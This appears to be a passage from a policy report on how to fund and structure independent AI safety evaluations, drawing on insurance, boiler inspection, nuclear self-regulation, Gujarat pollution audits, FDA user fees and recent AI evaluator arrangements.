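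The Judiciary Committee's staff countered that a certified developer would have little reason to do more than the certifier required. Companies that deploy a certified model would have a reason not to look for its dangers, because the defence would fail only if they caused harm intentionally. Certifiers competing for clients might lower their standards, and the only penalty they faced was losing their designation. The Consumer Attorneys of California added that courts can already consider good safety standards when deciding whether a company was careful, and that injured people should not lose their claims because of standards that turn out to be poor.

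An invented example shows how the two arguments fit together. A developer has a 5% chance each year of a $200m lawsuit and would normally lose half of such cases, so its expected liability is $5m a year. It can pay $1m for certification. It can also pay $2m for a precaution that halves the chance of a lawsuit but that the certifier doesn't require.

| Effect of certification in court | Chance of losing | Value of certification | Value of the precaution once certified |
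|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 50% | $0 | $2.5m |
| Counts as evidence | 47% | $0.3m | $2.35m |
| Presumption that is hard to overcome | 30% | $2m | $1.5m |
| Complete defence | 0% | $5m | $0 |

If certification counts only as evidence, the developer takes the precaution but doesn't pay to be certified, whereas a complete defence or a strong presumption leads the developer to pay for certification and skip the precaution. The stronger protection is worthwhile only if the certifier's tests prevent more harm than the precautions developers would otherwise take for fear of a lawsuit. Nobody could know in 2025 whether they would, because the certifiers and their tests did not yet exist.

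The federal SAFETY Act of 2002 offers strong protection more cautiously. It protects companies that sell anti-terrorism technology, such as explosives scanners, from some lawsuits after an attack. The Department of Homeland Security reviews each product and sets how much insurance the seller must carry, which also caps the seller's liability. At the higher level of protection, the seller is also presumed not liable unless it misled the department through fraud or wilful misconduct. Victims can still collect up to the insured amount. Courts have had very few chances to apply the law, so there is little evidence on whether it makes the products work better.

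California could have borrowed several of these features by capping damages instead of eliminating them, requiring insurance, and withdrawing the protection from any developer that hid a known fault from its certifier. A coalition of consumer and children's groups pointed out that, under the 2025 bill, a developer would have kept its defence even while the certifier was withdrawing the certificate.

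## Insurance premiums and inspections

The SAFETY Act requires insurance to compensate victims, but insurance can also lead to testing, because insurers earn more when there are fewer accidents to pay for. Boiler insurers spent about half of their premiums on inspections, while cyber insurers have relied mainly on questionnaires.

Insurance has this effect only if the policyholder would otherwise have to pay for the harm. A developer that can't be sued for a disaster has little reason to insure against one. The Institute for Law & AI's comments, published as *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), therefore warn that insurance probably won't work without liability.

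### How an insurer can cause testing

An insurer can inspect an applicant before selling a policy, then set the price according to what it finds, refuse to cover certain losses, or insist on repairs first. It can inspect again at renewal and raise the price if the policyholder has become careless. It also learns which precautions work from the claims of many customers, something no single customer could learn from its own few accidents. Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, add that insurers fund research, train policyholders and work with public regulators.

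In the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue for relying more on insurers. They say government regulators don't usually have better information than insurers and aren't paid for performance.

But insurance also makes policyholders less careful, because someone else will pay for their accidents. Economists call this *moral hazard*. In the first section's inequality, insurance reduces L by whatever the insurer would pay, so the developer tests less unless the premium or the policy's terms restore its incentive. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard.

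### When a test pays for itself

Suppose an insurer adds 25% to its expected payments to cover its costs and profit. The yearly premium is then

premium = 1.25 × q × min(H, M)

where q is the chance of an accident that year, H the harm it would do, and M the policy limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. A fully insured developer is considering a $1m test that would reduce q by two-fifths, because it would fix the faults it found.

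| Case (invented figures) | q without and with the test | H | M | Premium saved | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 5%, 3% | $200m | $200m | $5m | $4m |
| Insurer can't measure the improvement | 5%, 3% | $200m | $200m | $0 | $4m |
| Rare loss | 0.05%, 0.03% | $200m | $200m | $0.05m | $0.04m |
| Rare loss far above the limit | 0.05%, 0.03% | $20bn | $200m | $0.05m | $4m |

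The developer buys the test only in the first case. The developer is right to skip the test for the rare $200m loss, since it would cost 25 times as much as the harm it prevents. But the developer also skips the test that would prevent $4m of expected harm from a $20bn disaster, because the insurer would pay only the first $200m, so it has no reason to offer a larger discount. A higher policy limit helps only up to a point. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once the damage would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible policy, the company has no financial reason to prevent further damage.

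Rare losses are also hard to price. If nine developers each had a 0.05% chance of an accident every year, their insurer would wait about 220 years on average for its first claim. The insurer would have to judge the risk from inspections and models of how accidents happen, because it would have no claims to learn from.

### Steam boilers

Boiler insurance grew out of inspection. After an explosion in 1854, steam users in Manchester formed an association that inspected boilers but did not pay for explosions. An insurer combined inspection and insurance in 1859, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company did the same in the United States from 1866, so it could lose money if its inspectors passed a dangerous boiler. According to Munich Re's *The history of HSB*, its founders saw the insurance both as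 an incentive to inspect and as a guarantee that the inspection was good.

Hartford initially charged between 1% and 1.5% of the sum insured each year. A plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover paid $40, or up to $60 if it ran them at higher pressure. Between 1906 and 1915, inspectors found about 1.69 million defects, 11% of them dangerous. In 1915 alone they found 1,489 overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge. These figures are good evidence that boiler insurance paid for real testing.

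It is harder to show that insurance reduced explosions. Munich Re says that American boilers exploded almost once every four days in the 1850s, or about 90 times a year. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported in 1881 that Hartford's records showed 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people. *Steam*, an engineering handbook, gives 198 for 1887 and a similar annual average for the previous ten years. Recorded explosions therefore increased after Hartford opened, but so did the number of boilers, and people probably recorded a larger share of explosions.

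British figures have the same problem. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* counts 248 explosions in the 1850s and 483 in the 1860s, after voluntary inspection had begun. Better records and the spread of steam power explain part of the increase, but deaths rose faster than the horsepower of stationary engines. Because inspection was voluntary, careless owners could avoid it.

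The most encouraging figures come from Germany. After a boiler exploded at a Mannheim brewery in 1865, owners formed an association to inspect and insure boilers, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV*. TÜV Nord's *A Brief History of the Steam Engine* explains that the police, and later official surveyors, had previously inspected boilers, usually without the necessary expertise. Meile der Innovationen reports that the first Mannheim inspector found far fewer faults on his second round. Other cities copied the association, and the associations became the TÜVs, which now also inspect cars and many other machines.

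TÜV Rheinland, a successor to the boiler inspection associations, reports 18 explosions among 60,000 German boilers in 1879 and, twenty years later, 14 among about 140,000. The yearly rate fell by two-thirds, from 3 per 10,000 boilers to 1. But steel and boiler design improved over the same period, and there is no comparison with uninspected boilers. The associations had also replaced state inspectors, so the figures are better evidence about expert inspection than about insurance premiums.

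Regulation may have worked as well. American railway companies mostly didn't insure their locomotive boilers, which often exploded. Federal regulators then began to oversee their design, construction and inspection, and a few years later Fitch noticed a recent fall in explosions.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Another accident could have turned the public against every nuclear plant, and by December the American industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its own members. About every two years, the institute sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. Many of the team's members are engineers on loan from other plants. They watch operators at work, interview staff and check maintenance. The institute then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps its reports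 confidential but tells the heads of the other companies how each plant did.

The plants' owners also created a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited pays for damage to members' plants and for replacement electricity while a plant is closed. It requires members to belong to the institute and considers the institute's grades when setting premiums. A separate company, American Nuclear Insurers, covers harm to the public. Trout reports that it employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly, and adjusts premiums by an "Engineering Rating Factor" based on those inspections.

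American nuclear plants became more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. But government regulation also became stricter after 1979, and each shutdown cost the owner money, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the institute. The effect of premiums is even harder to isolate, because a bad grade also embarrassed executives in front of their peers.

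The institute's private inspectors had repeatedly criticised how the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was run, but they had no power to shut it. Federal regulators closed it in March 1987 after learning that control-room operators slept on duty. The institute later complained to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

AI developers would find this system harder to copy. Most American electricity companies were local monopolies in 1979, so they could show one another their problems without losing customers. An AI developer would be letting its rivals' engineers see how it builds its products.

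### Why cyber insurance changed little

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting to find out how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would identify the most effective protections and offer discounts to companies that used them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that the market grew but did little to improve security.

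Thoroughly inspecting a large company's security takes a lot of expert work, so insurers mainly ask applicants to fill in questionnaires. A company can truthfully say that it encrypts data even if it does so badly. In 2022 the insurer Travelers discovered only after an attack that a customer had wrongly claimed to protect all its servers with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. Travelers sued to cancel the policy and the customer agreed to the cancellation, but this came too late to prevent the attack.

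Because insurers can't easily judge a customer's security, most base premiums on the customer's revenue and industry. Better protection then doesn't lower the premium, as in the second row of the table above. Insurers also lack data, since companies keep many attacks secret and attackers change their methods. Some insurers avoid collecting details of an incident because plaintiffs might obtain them and use them against the policyholder.

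Trout is more positive and points out that cyber insurers have mostly priced the total risk well. Two attacks in 2017 caused about $3bn of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of that year's premiums in claims. But an insurer can profit by charging the right average price even if it can't tell careful customers from careless ones. Claims rose sharply around 2020. Schwarcz and Wolff blame a wave of ransomware that insurers had failed to predict, while Trout regards the rise as a side effect of the pandemic.

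Cyber insurers have had some effect on security through the conditions they set for getting a policy. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits them with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. This is plausible because insurers can check whether a company has this protection much more easily than they can assess its overall security. The low claim rate among British companies with a Cyber Essentials certificate is weaker evidence, since careful companies are more likely to get one.

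### The dispute over regulation by insurance

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that insurers rarely make policyholders safer than they would have been without insurance. Deductibles, inspections and discounts mostly limit the extra carelessness that insurance causes. Competition discourages insurers from doing more, because if one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower premium. A liability insurer can also save money by helping customers avoid lawsuits, for example with box-ticking exercises, even if those customers cause just as much harm.

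Trout accepts that insurers often fail in these ways, but argues that they can do better under the right conditions. Insurance should help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the customer, because the market gives companies little reason to prevent them and executives tend to underestimate them. A specialised insurer with no competitors keeps the benefit of its own safety research. Insurers also give more attention to large policies, and people in the industry told Trout that this is especially true above about $100m.

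Research on pollution offers some support for this. The economists Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied leaks from underground fuel tanks after one American state closed a public fund that had paid for cleaning them up. Owners had to buy private insurance instead, and insurers charged more for riskier tanks. Leaks became more than 20% less frequent than they would otherwise have been. This evidence is stronger than the boiler and nuclear histories because the study compared the state with others that kept their funds. But unlike AI systems, fuel tanks are numerous and similar, and an insurer can easily check their age and construction.

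Trout's preferred policy would require a few leading developers to each carry at least $2bn of liability cover for specified catastrophes. Insurers couldn't exclude chemical, biological or nuclear harm, or the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers couldn't use a *captive*, an insurer that covers only its parent company, because a captive would have little reason to be stricter than the parent wanted.

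Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the pattern of cyber insurance, and prefer regulations that require companies to test their systems and report harm. Trout replies that even crude premiums would discourage developers from releasing AI too quickly, because premiums would rise with the scale of their operations. That may be true, but a premium based only on scale wouldn't reward testing. To reward testing, an insurer would have to inspect each developer or make cover depend on specific tests.

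The legal standard also affects an insurer's incentives. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it was less careful than it should have been, and courts often judge this by industry practice. Trout warns that an insurer covering the whole industry could therefore save money by keeping everyone's standards low. Under strict liability, where the developer pays even if it was careful, the insurer saves money only if there is less harm or fewer claims succeed.

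### The market for AI insurance

Most AI insurance covers everyday business losses. Start-ups including Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) compete to sell it or help insurers price it, according to a post for the Institute for Law & AI by an AIUC employee. Trout also works for AIUC, although the company didn't fund the 2025 article.

Armilla, which launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025, tests a customer's AI model before covering it. If a chatbot gave correct answers 95% of the time at first but only 85% later, the policy might pay for the resulting losses. The insurer needs this test because the first result determines what counts as a fault.

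AIUC sells insurance together with a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. An auditor checks the company's controls, and at least every three months testers try to make the product fail. AIUC has advertised policies of up to $50m for products that meet the standard. In Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, AIUC's founders argue that insurance can make AI safer, as it once made buildings in Philadelphia safer from fire. An insurer that writes a lax standard will pay more claims, which makes AIUC-1 certification more credible than TRUSTe's website seal. That advantage shrinks if the company running the tests passes most of the losses to other insurers.

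Large insurers have been trying to limit their exposure. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard insurance forms, has offered American insurers optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies.

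These exclusions could lead to more testing. Business customers usually expect an AI supplier to have liability insurance, according to Trout. If ordinary policies no longer cover AI, a supplier may have to buy a specialised policy and pass whatever tests the insurer requires. But if no insurer will cover the risk at a reasonable price, an exclusion only moves the loss back to the developer or its victims.

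Policy limits are tiny compared with the losses a catastrophe could cause. Trout estimates that the commercial market could insure one company for at most about $20bn, and AIUC's $50m limit is 0.25% of that. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300m of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. By comparison, Anthropic had agreed the month before to pay $1.5bn to settle a copyright lawsuit. Existing policies also almost always exclude nuclear harm, acts resembling war and failures of critical infrastructure. Today's AI insurance therefore rewards tests for wrong answers and data leaks much more than tests for dangerous capabilities.

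### What governments can do

Governments could start by requiring the frontier developers they contract with to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends. The paper also recommends that governments decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions, so that companies know what their policies cover.

A general requirement like Trout's could pay for far more testing. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, and that few would sell more than $500m. At 10%, a $2bn policy would cost $200m a year. If the insurer spent half of that on inspections, as boiler insurers did, each developer's inspections would receive $100m a year, more than the $71m METR raised from donors over six months.

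If premiums matched the invented accident rates above, increasing the policy limit from $200m to $2bn would raise the saving from the $1m test to only $0.5m, so the developer still wouldn't pay for the test. But a premium of 10% of the limit would mostly reflect how little the insurer knows. If the insurer learned enough from the test to lower the rate from 10% to 9.9%, the developer would save $2m. Real premiums might therefore give developers more reason to test than the formula suggests, at least until insurers understood the risk better.

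Since few insurers would offer a $2bn policy, Trout suggests that governments encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make ordinary insurers provide joint cover if the developers don't. A mutual could pay for shared tests that every developer needs but none wants to fund alone. Its members would have a reason to inspect one another strictly, because they would share the cost of an accident. But they would also control the inspector, and might all prefer a cheap inspection if they thought an accident was unlikely. A public regulator could reduce this risk by setting a minimum standard and repeating some inspections.

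A public *backstop*, in which the government pays losses above a set amount, would make insurers more willing to offer cover. The United States created one for terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, but doesn't charge insurers for it in advance. For AI, Trout would charge a premium based on risk, since a free guarantee makes people less careful. A flat charge would be little better. The American oil spill fund, for example, depends mainly on a fixed tax per barrel, so careful and careless companies pay the same rate.

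American law requires about $500m of private liability insurance for each large nuclear site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors must contribute, up to a total of about $16bn. Each company therefore has a financial reason to want the others inspected. A similar scheme for AI would have only a few leading developers, so each would have to contribute far more to reach the same total, and one that had caused a disaster might be unable to pay its share.

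Finally, governments could collect the data that insurers lack. In the United States, Congress took until 2022, ten years after officials had met to promote cyber insurance, to pass a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff recommend starting much earlier for AI. If developers also had to report near misses and failed tests, insurers could learn about rare dangers without waiting for a catastrophe. Developers would report more fully if plaintiffs couldn't use these reports in court, which they can do with California's audits.

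## How evaluators are chosen, paid and checked

Tax credits, purchasing rules and insurance can lead developers to spend more on third-party evaluators. In the *client-pays model*, the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, so it can replace one that reports too many faults. Pollution audits of factories in western India provide the best evidence that this arrangement corrupts testing and that a government can fix it.

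### How more spending can buy lenient tests

A developer can get a lenient test even from an honest evaluator. Suppose one honest evaluator's methods find a serious fault in 30% of the systems it tests, and another's find one in 10%. If developers earn a reward for any completed test, they will prefer the second evaluator, and a bigger reward will only bring that evaluator more work.

An evaluator may also soften its findings to keep a client. It gains from doing so if

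r × V > b × K

where r is how much an honest but unfavourable report raises the chance of losing the client, V the future profit from keeping the client, b the chance that someone exposes a softened report, and K what the evaluator would then lose. As an invented example, let r be 50%, V $2m, b 10% and K a $15m fine. An honest report costs the evaluator $1m on average and a softened one costs it $1.5m, so it reports honestly. If a subsidy then doubles the developer's testing budget and V rises to $4m, an honest report costs $2m and the evaluator softens it. The government has paid for more testing and got less accurate results.

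Larger budgets would do less damage if K rose with them, for example because an exposed evaluator would lose all its other clients. But a valuable reputation isn't always enough to keep a firm honest. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Andersen lost its worldwide business as a result.

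A regulator can bring r close to zero by choosing the evaluator, and can raise b by having someone repeat part of the evaluator's work. Researchers tried both at once in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, a court order in Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, for about a day each time, and measures the pollution in the factory's waste water and chimney gases. Under the original system, the factory chose and paid the auditor. Rules meant to protect auditors' independence already barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to ban auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid only about $480 per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about $800,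 so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. The sample was all 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed an audit from a private firm. Most were textile factories. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

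- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeats are called *back-checks*.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

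The colleges never audited this class of factory, so they had no clients to protect. The researchers measured accuracy by taking the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant. They divided it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings vary, so that they could average across pollutants. The most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter earned $800 and the least accurate quarter earned $700. The average fee stayed at $900, so accuracy pay didn't add to the cost of the audits.

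### What happened to readings and pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but back-checks found that only 41% did. Auditors put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of back-checks fell in that range. A reading just below the limit makes a factory look compliant without raising suspicion. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed the factory was within the limit.

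The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%, but auditors still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, where only 14% of back-check readings fell. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from better auditors joining the new system.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old system. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the overall effect is uncertain because a few factories under the old system were extremely dirty. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11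 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, where the regulator was most likely to act on an honest report. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in under 10% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, and in over 70% when they found more than ten times the limit.

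About 70% of factories submitted an audit under either system, but auditors reported more honestly under the new one. The researchers tentatively estimate that the changes cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300.

### Why the parts are hard to separate

Every factory in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Testing each part separately would have required many more factories.

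When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution under the new system immediately rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests that the pay mattered, although something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence that back-checks mattered is weaker. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also back-checked some factories under the old system, and audit firms that had recently been checked reported more accurately at those factories.

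Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform also depend on one another. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money or pass it back to the factory. If the regulator checks their work but factories still choose them, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. And if the regulator assigns auditors without setting an adequate fee, they may not be able to afford the measurements.

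Gujarat has adopted only part of the package. The regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but they needed the court's approval and didn't start until 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* presents the reform as a result of the experiment. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the state introduced random assignment and fixed fees, but that in 2019 officials were still reviewing the auditors' reports instead of having the readings repeated. It suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay. Two other states considered the system but didn't adopt it. If the parts depend on one another, Gujarat's version may work less well than the experimental one.

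The researchers had raised some of the money in the experiment's central pool, so the results don't show how factories would react if they had to pay into it themselves.

### Adapting the system to AI

Random assignment is harder when there are few evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI, and many specialise in one kind of risk. A regulator could draw at random from the evaluators qualified for a particular test. It could also keep each evaluator with the same developer for two or three years, because learning how a developer works takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for the same reason.

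Back-checks should cover part of every assessment. If an evaluator does three assessments a year and each has a 20% chance of being repeated in full, there is a 51% chance that nobody checks any of its work that year. Repeating a random fifth of the tests in each assessment would cost about the same and leave no assessment unchecked. The second team would need the same version of the model, the same level of access and the original records. It would also have to allow for random variation in the model's answers to the same question.

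Paying evaluators for accuracy suits structured evaluations, such as measuring how often a model refuses harmful requests, because a second team can repeat the measurement. Open-ended red-teaming has no correct result to check against. For that work, a regulator could instead withhold part of the fee for six months and pay it only if nobody else finds a serious fault that the evaluator should have caught. Someone would have to judge which faults the evaluator should have caught, and that judgment would be easier to dispute than a measurement such as a pollution reading.

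### Who could pay instead

| Funding model | Who chooses the evaluator | Where the money comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays | The developer | The developer | Leniency can win repeat business |
| Pooled fund | A neutral body | Several developers, donors or government | Voluntary contributors can leave |
| Levy | A public or industry body | A compulsory charge on developers | Usually needs a law |
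| Government grant | Officials | Taxpayers | Depends on politics and budgets |
| User fee | A public agency, which may do the work itself | A set charge for each review | The agency may come to rely on the fees |

Who chooses the evaluator matters more than who pays. A developer can safely pay the whole bill if it can't choose the evaluator, influence the fee or end the contract. In Rehse and colleagues' proposal, for example, the developer pays but an independent organiser recruits the red-teamers. A government grant doesn't make an evaluation independent if the developer uses it to hire whichever evaluator it likes.

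A levy can also finance a pooled fund, in which case a developer can't threaten to withdraw its money after a bad report. But a levy doesn't reward any particular developer for testing more, so it has to come with a rule requiring developers to give evaluators access.

Brundage and colleagues add two other possible payers, insurers and large business customers. They think insurers deserve particular attention because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But they don't recommend any one funding model, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform. The Gujarat experiment is one of the few sources of such evidence.

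### What drug-review fees achieved

User fees have been used longest in American drug regulation. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay the FDA to review their applications. The fee for a new drug with clinical data is now more than $4m. In return, the agency aims to complete most reviews by set deadlines. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it can't take the application to a more lenient American agency.

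GAO's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) reports that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The fees probably caused at least part of this drop, because they let the FDA hire more reviewers.

The evidence on safety is mixed. GAO found that companies withdrew about 3.1% of the new drugs approved between 1985 and 1992 for safety reasons, and about 3.5% of those approved between 1993 and 2000. Withdrawals are so rare that this difference could easily be chance. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then were more likely to have safety problems later, such as withdrawals or severe new warnings. Difficult applications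 may take longer to review, which could explain part of this pattern, but rushed decisions are also a plausible cause.

Faster reviews also help patients who need a new drug. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimates that quicker access saved 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs took at most 56,000. On those figures, the fees were worthwhile even if they led to some bad approvals.

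An AI testing agency could use fixed fees to hire scarce experts without letting developers choose who tests them. It should be more cautious about deadlines, because if developers can release a model whenever the agency runs out of time, they gain by submitting their records late. The agency could count the deadline from the day the records are complete. The fees should also pay for testing after release, since American law at first let the FDA spend drug companies' fees only on work before approval, and later allowed it to spend them on monitoring drugs already on sale.

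### A fund for AI assessments

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay the evaluators of general-purpose AI. The largest developers would contribute a share of their capital spending on such AI, for example 0.05%. For companies that spend between $19bn and $100bn, that is roughly $10m to $50m each, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to the audit fees of large American companies. Philanthropists could also contribute.

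The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start the fund, but an independent nonprofit would run it with advice from companies and civil society. The nonprofit would set minimum qualifications for evaluators and approve a list of methods that would change over time. Evaluators would move to a different developer after a set period. They would have a protected way to report interference, and developers that retaliated would face sanctions.

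The plan removes the most obvious conflict of interest, and it would raise $200m a year if four companies each spent $100bn. But because the fund is voluntary, a company that supplies a quarter of the money could leave after a critical report. That gives the fund's managers the same reason to avoid offending the company that an evaluator has under the client-pays model. The managers could reduce this risk by collecting contributions several years in advance.

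Charging a share of capital spending also treats companies differently depending on whether they build or rent their computing power. A developer that builds its own data centres has a large capital budget, while one that rents the same capacity may record most of the cost as an operating expense. Charging a share of total spending on computing would be fairer.

Rotating auditors is useful but weak on its own, because the next client could also be looking for a lenient auditor. Before the experiment began, Gujarat already barred audit firms from working at the same factory for more than three consecutive years, yet nearly a third of readings were falsely reported as within pollution limits. Koivula and Tlaie mention having a second person check the work, but a fund modelled on Gujarat would also commission unannounced back-checks from an organisation that wasn't competing for the same contracts.

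### What makes an AI audit rigorous

An independent evaluator with too little access can still produce a superficial report. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It would cover misuse, unintended system behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The auditor would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because testing one model can't show whether staff ignore warnings or leave the model poorly secured.

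Their paper ranks audits on four *AI Assurance Levels*. At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and its conclusions mostly cover a particular system. This matched the best practice in AI when the paper appeared in January 2026. At the second, the auditor gets more non-public information, takes fewer of the company's statements on trust and looks at risks across the company. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the third or fourth level in practice.

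The auditor should choose its own measures instead of confirming results the developer has selected. The developer may correct factual errors but should not influence the conclusions. Each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and should expire when those conditions change, such as when the developer updates the model. To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts prevent developers from shopping around for favourable auditors, and that staff wait before moving between auditor and developer.

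Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress set up that board in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Audited companies still pay their auditors, so the board tries to raise b and K in the formula above but does not change r. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, studied foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors the board could inspect gave more warnings that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than auditors in countries that barred its inspectors.

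Inspections of auditors work only if the auditors can't predict which audits will be inspected. Some senior staff at KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect, and KPMG staff then revised the paperwork for some of those audits. In 2019 the firm paid $50m to settle charges over this and over cheating on training exams.

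### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. These teams tested GPT-5 for deception and offensive hacking skills, among other things. Outsiders learn little from such tests about how a company trains and guards its models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, therefore promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

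Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will red-team Anthropic's models, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1bn over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but it acknowledged a weakness of the client-pays model by saying that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Accenture will be less dependent on any one developer because, as ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes, it will work with others too.

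On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that independent evaluators should not belong to AI companies or answer to them, should have no other significant business with them, and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture probably fails the second condition. In December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic to help large companies adopt Claude, so a damaging report could hurt Accenture's sales. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict when it audited Enron while also selling it advice.

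The agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, is stronger. METR's six researchers get roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and METR funds the work itself. Anthropic can't veto what the researchers publish about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can say publicly that it considers a redaction excessive, without revealing the redacted material. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the need is strong enough. The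 six researchers can't share their work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

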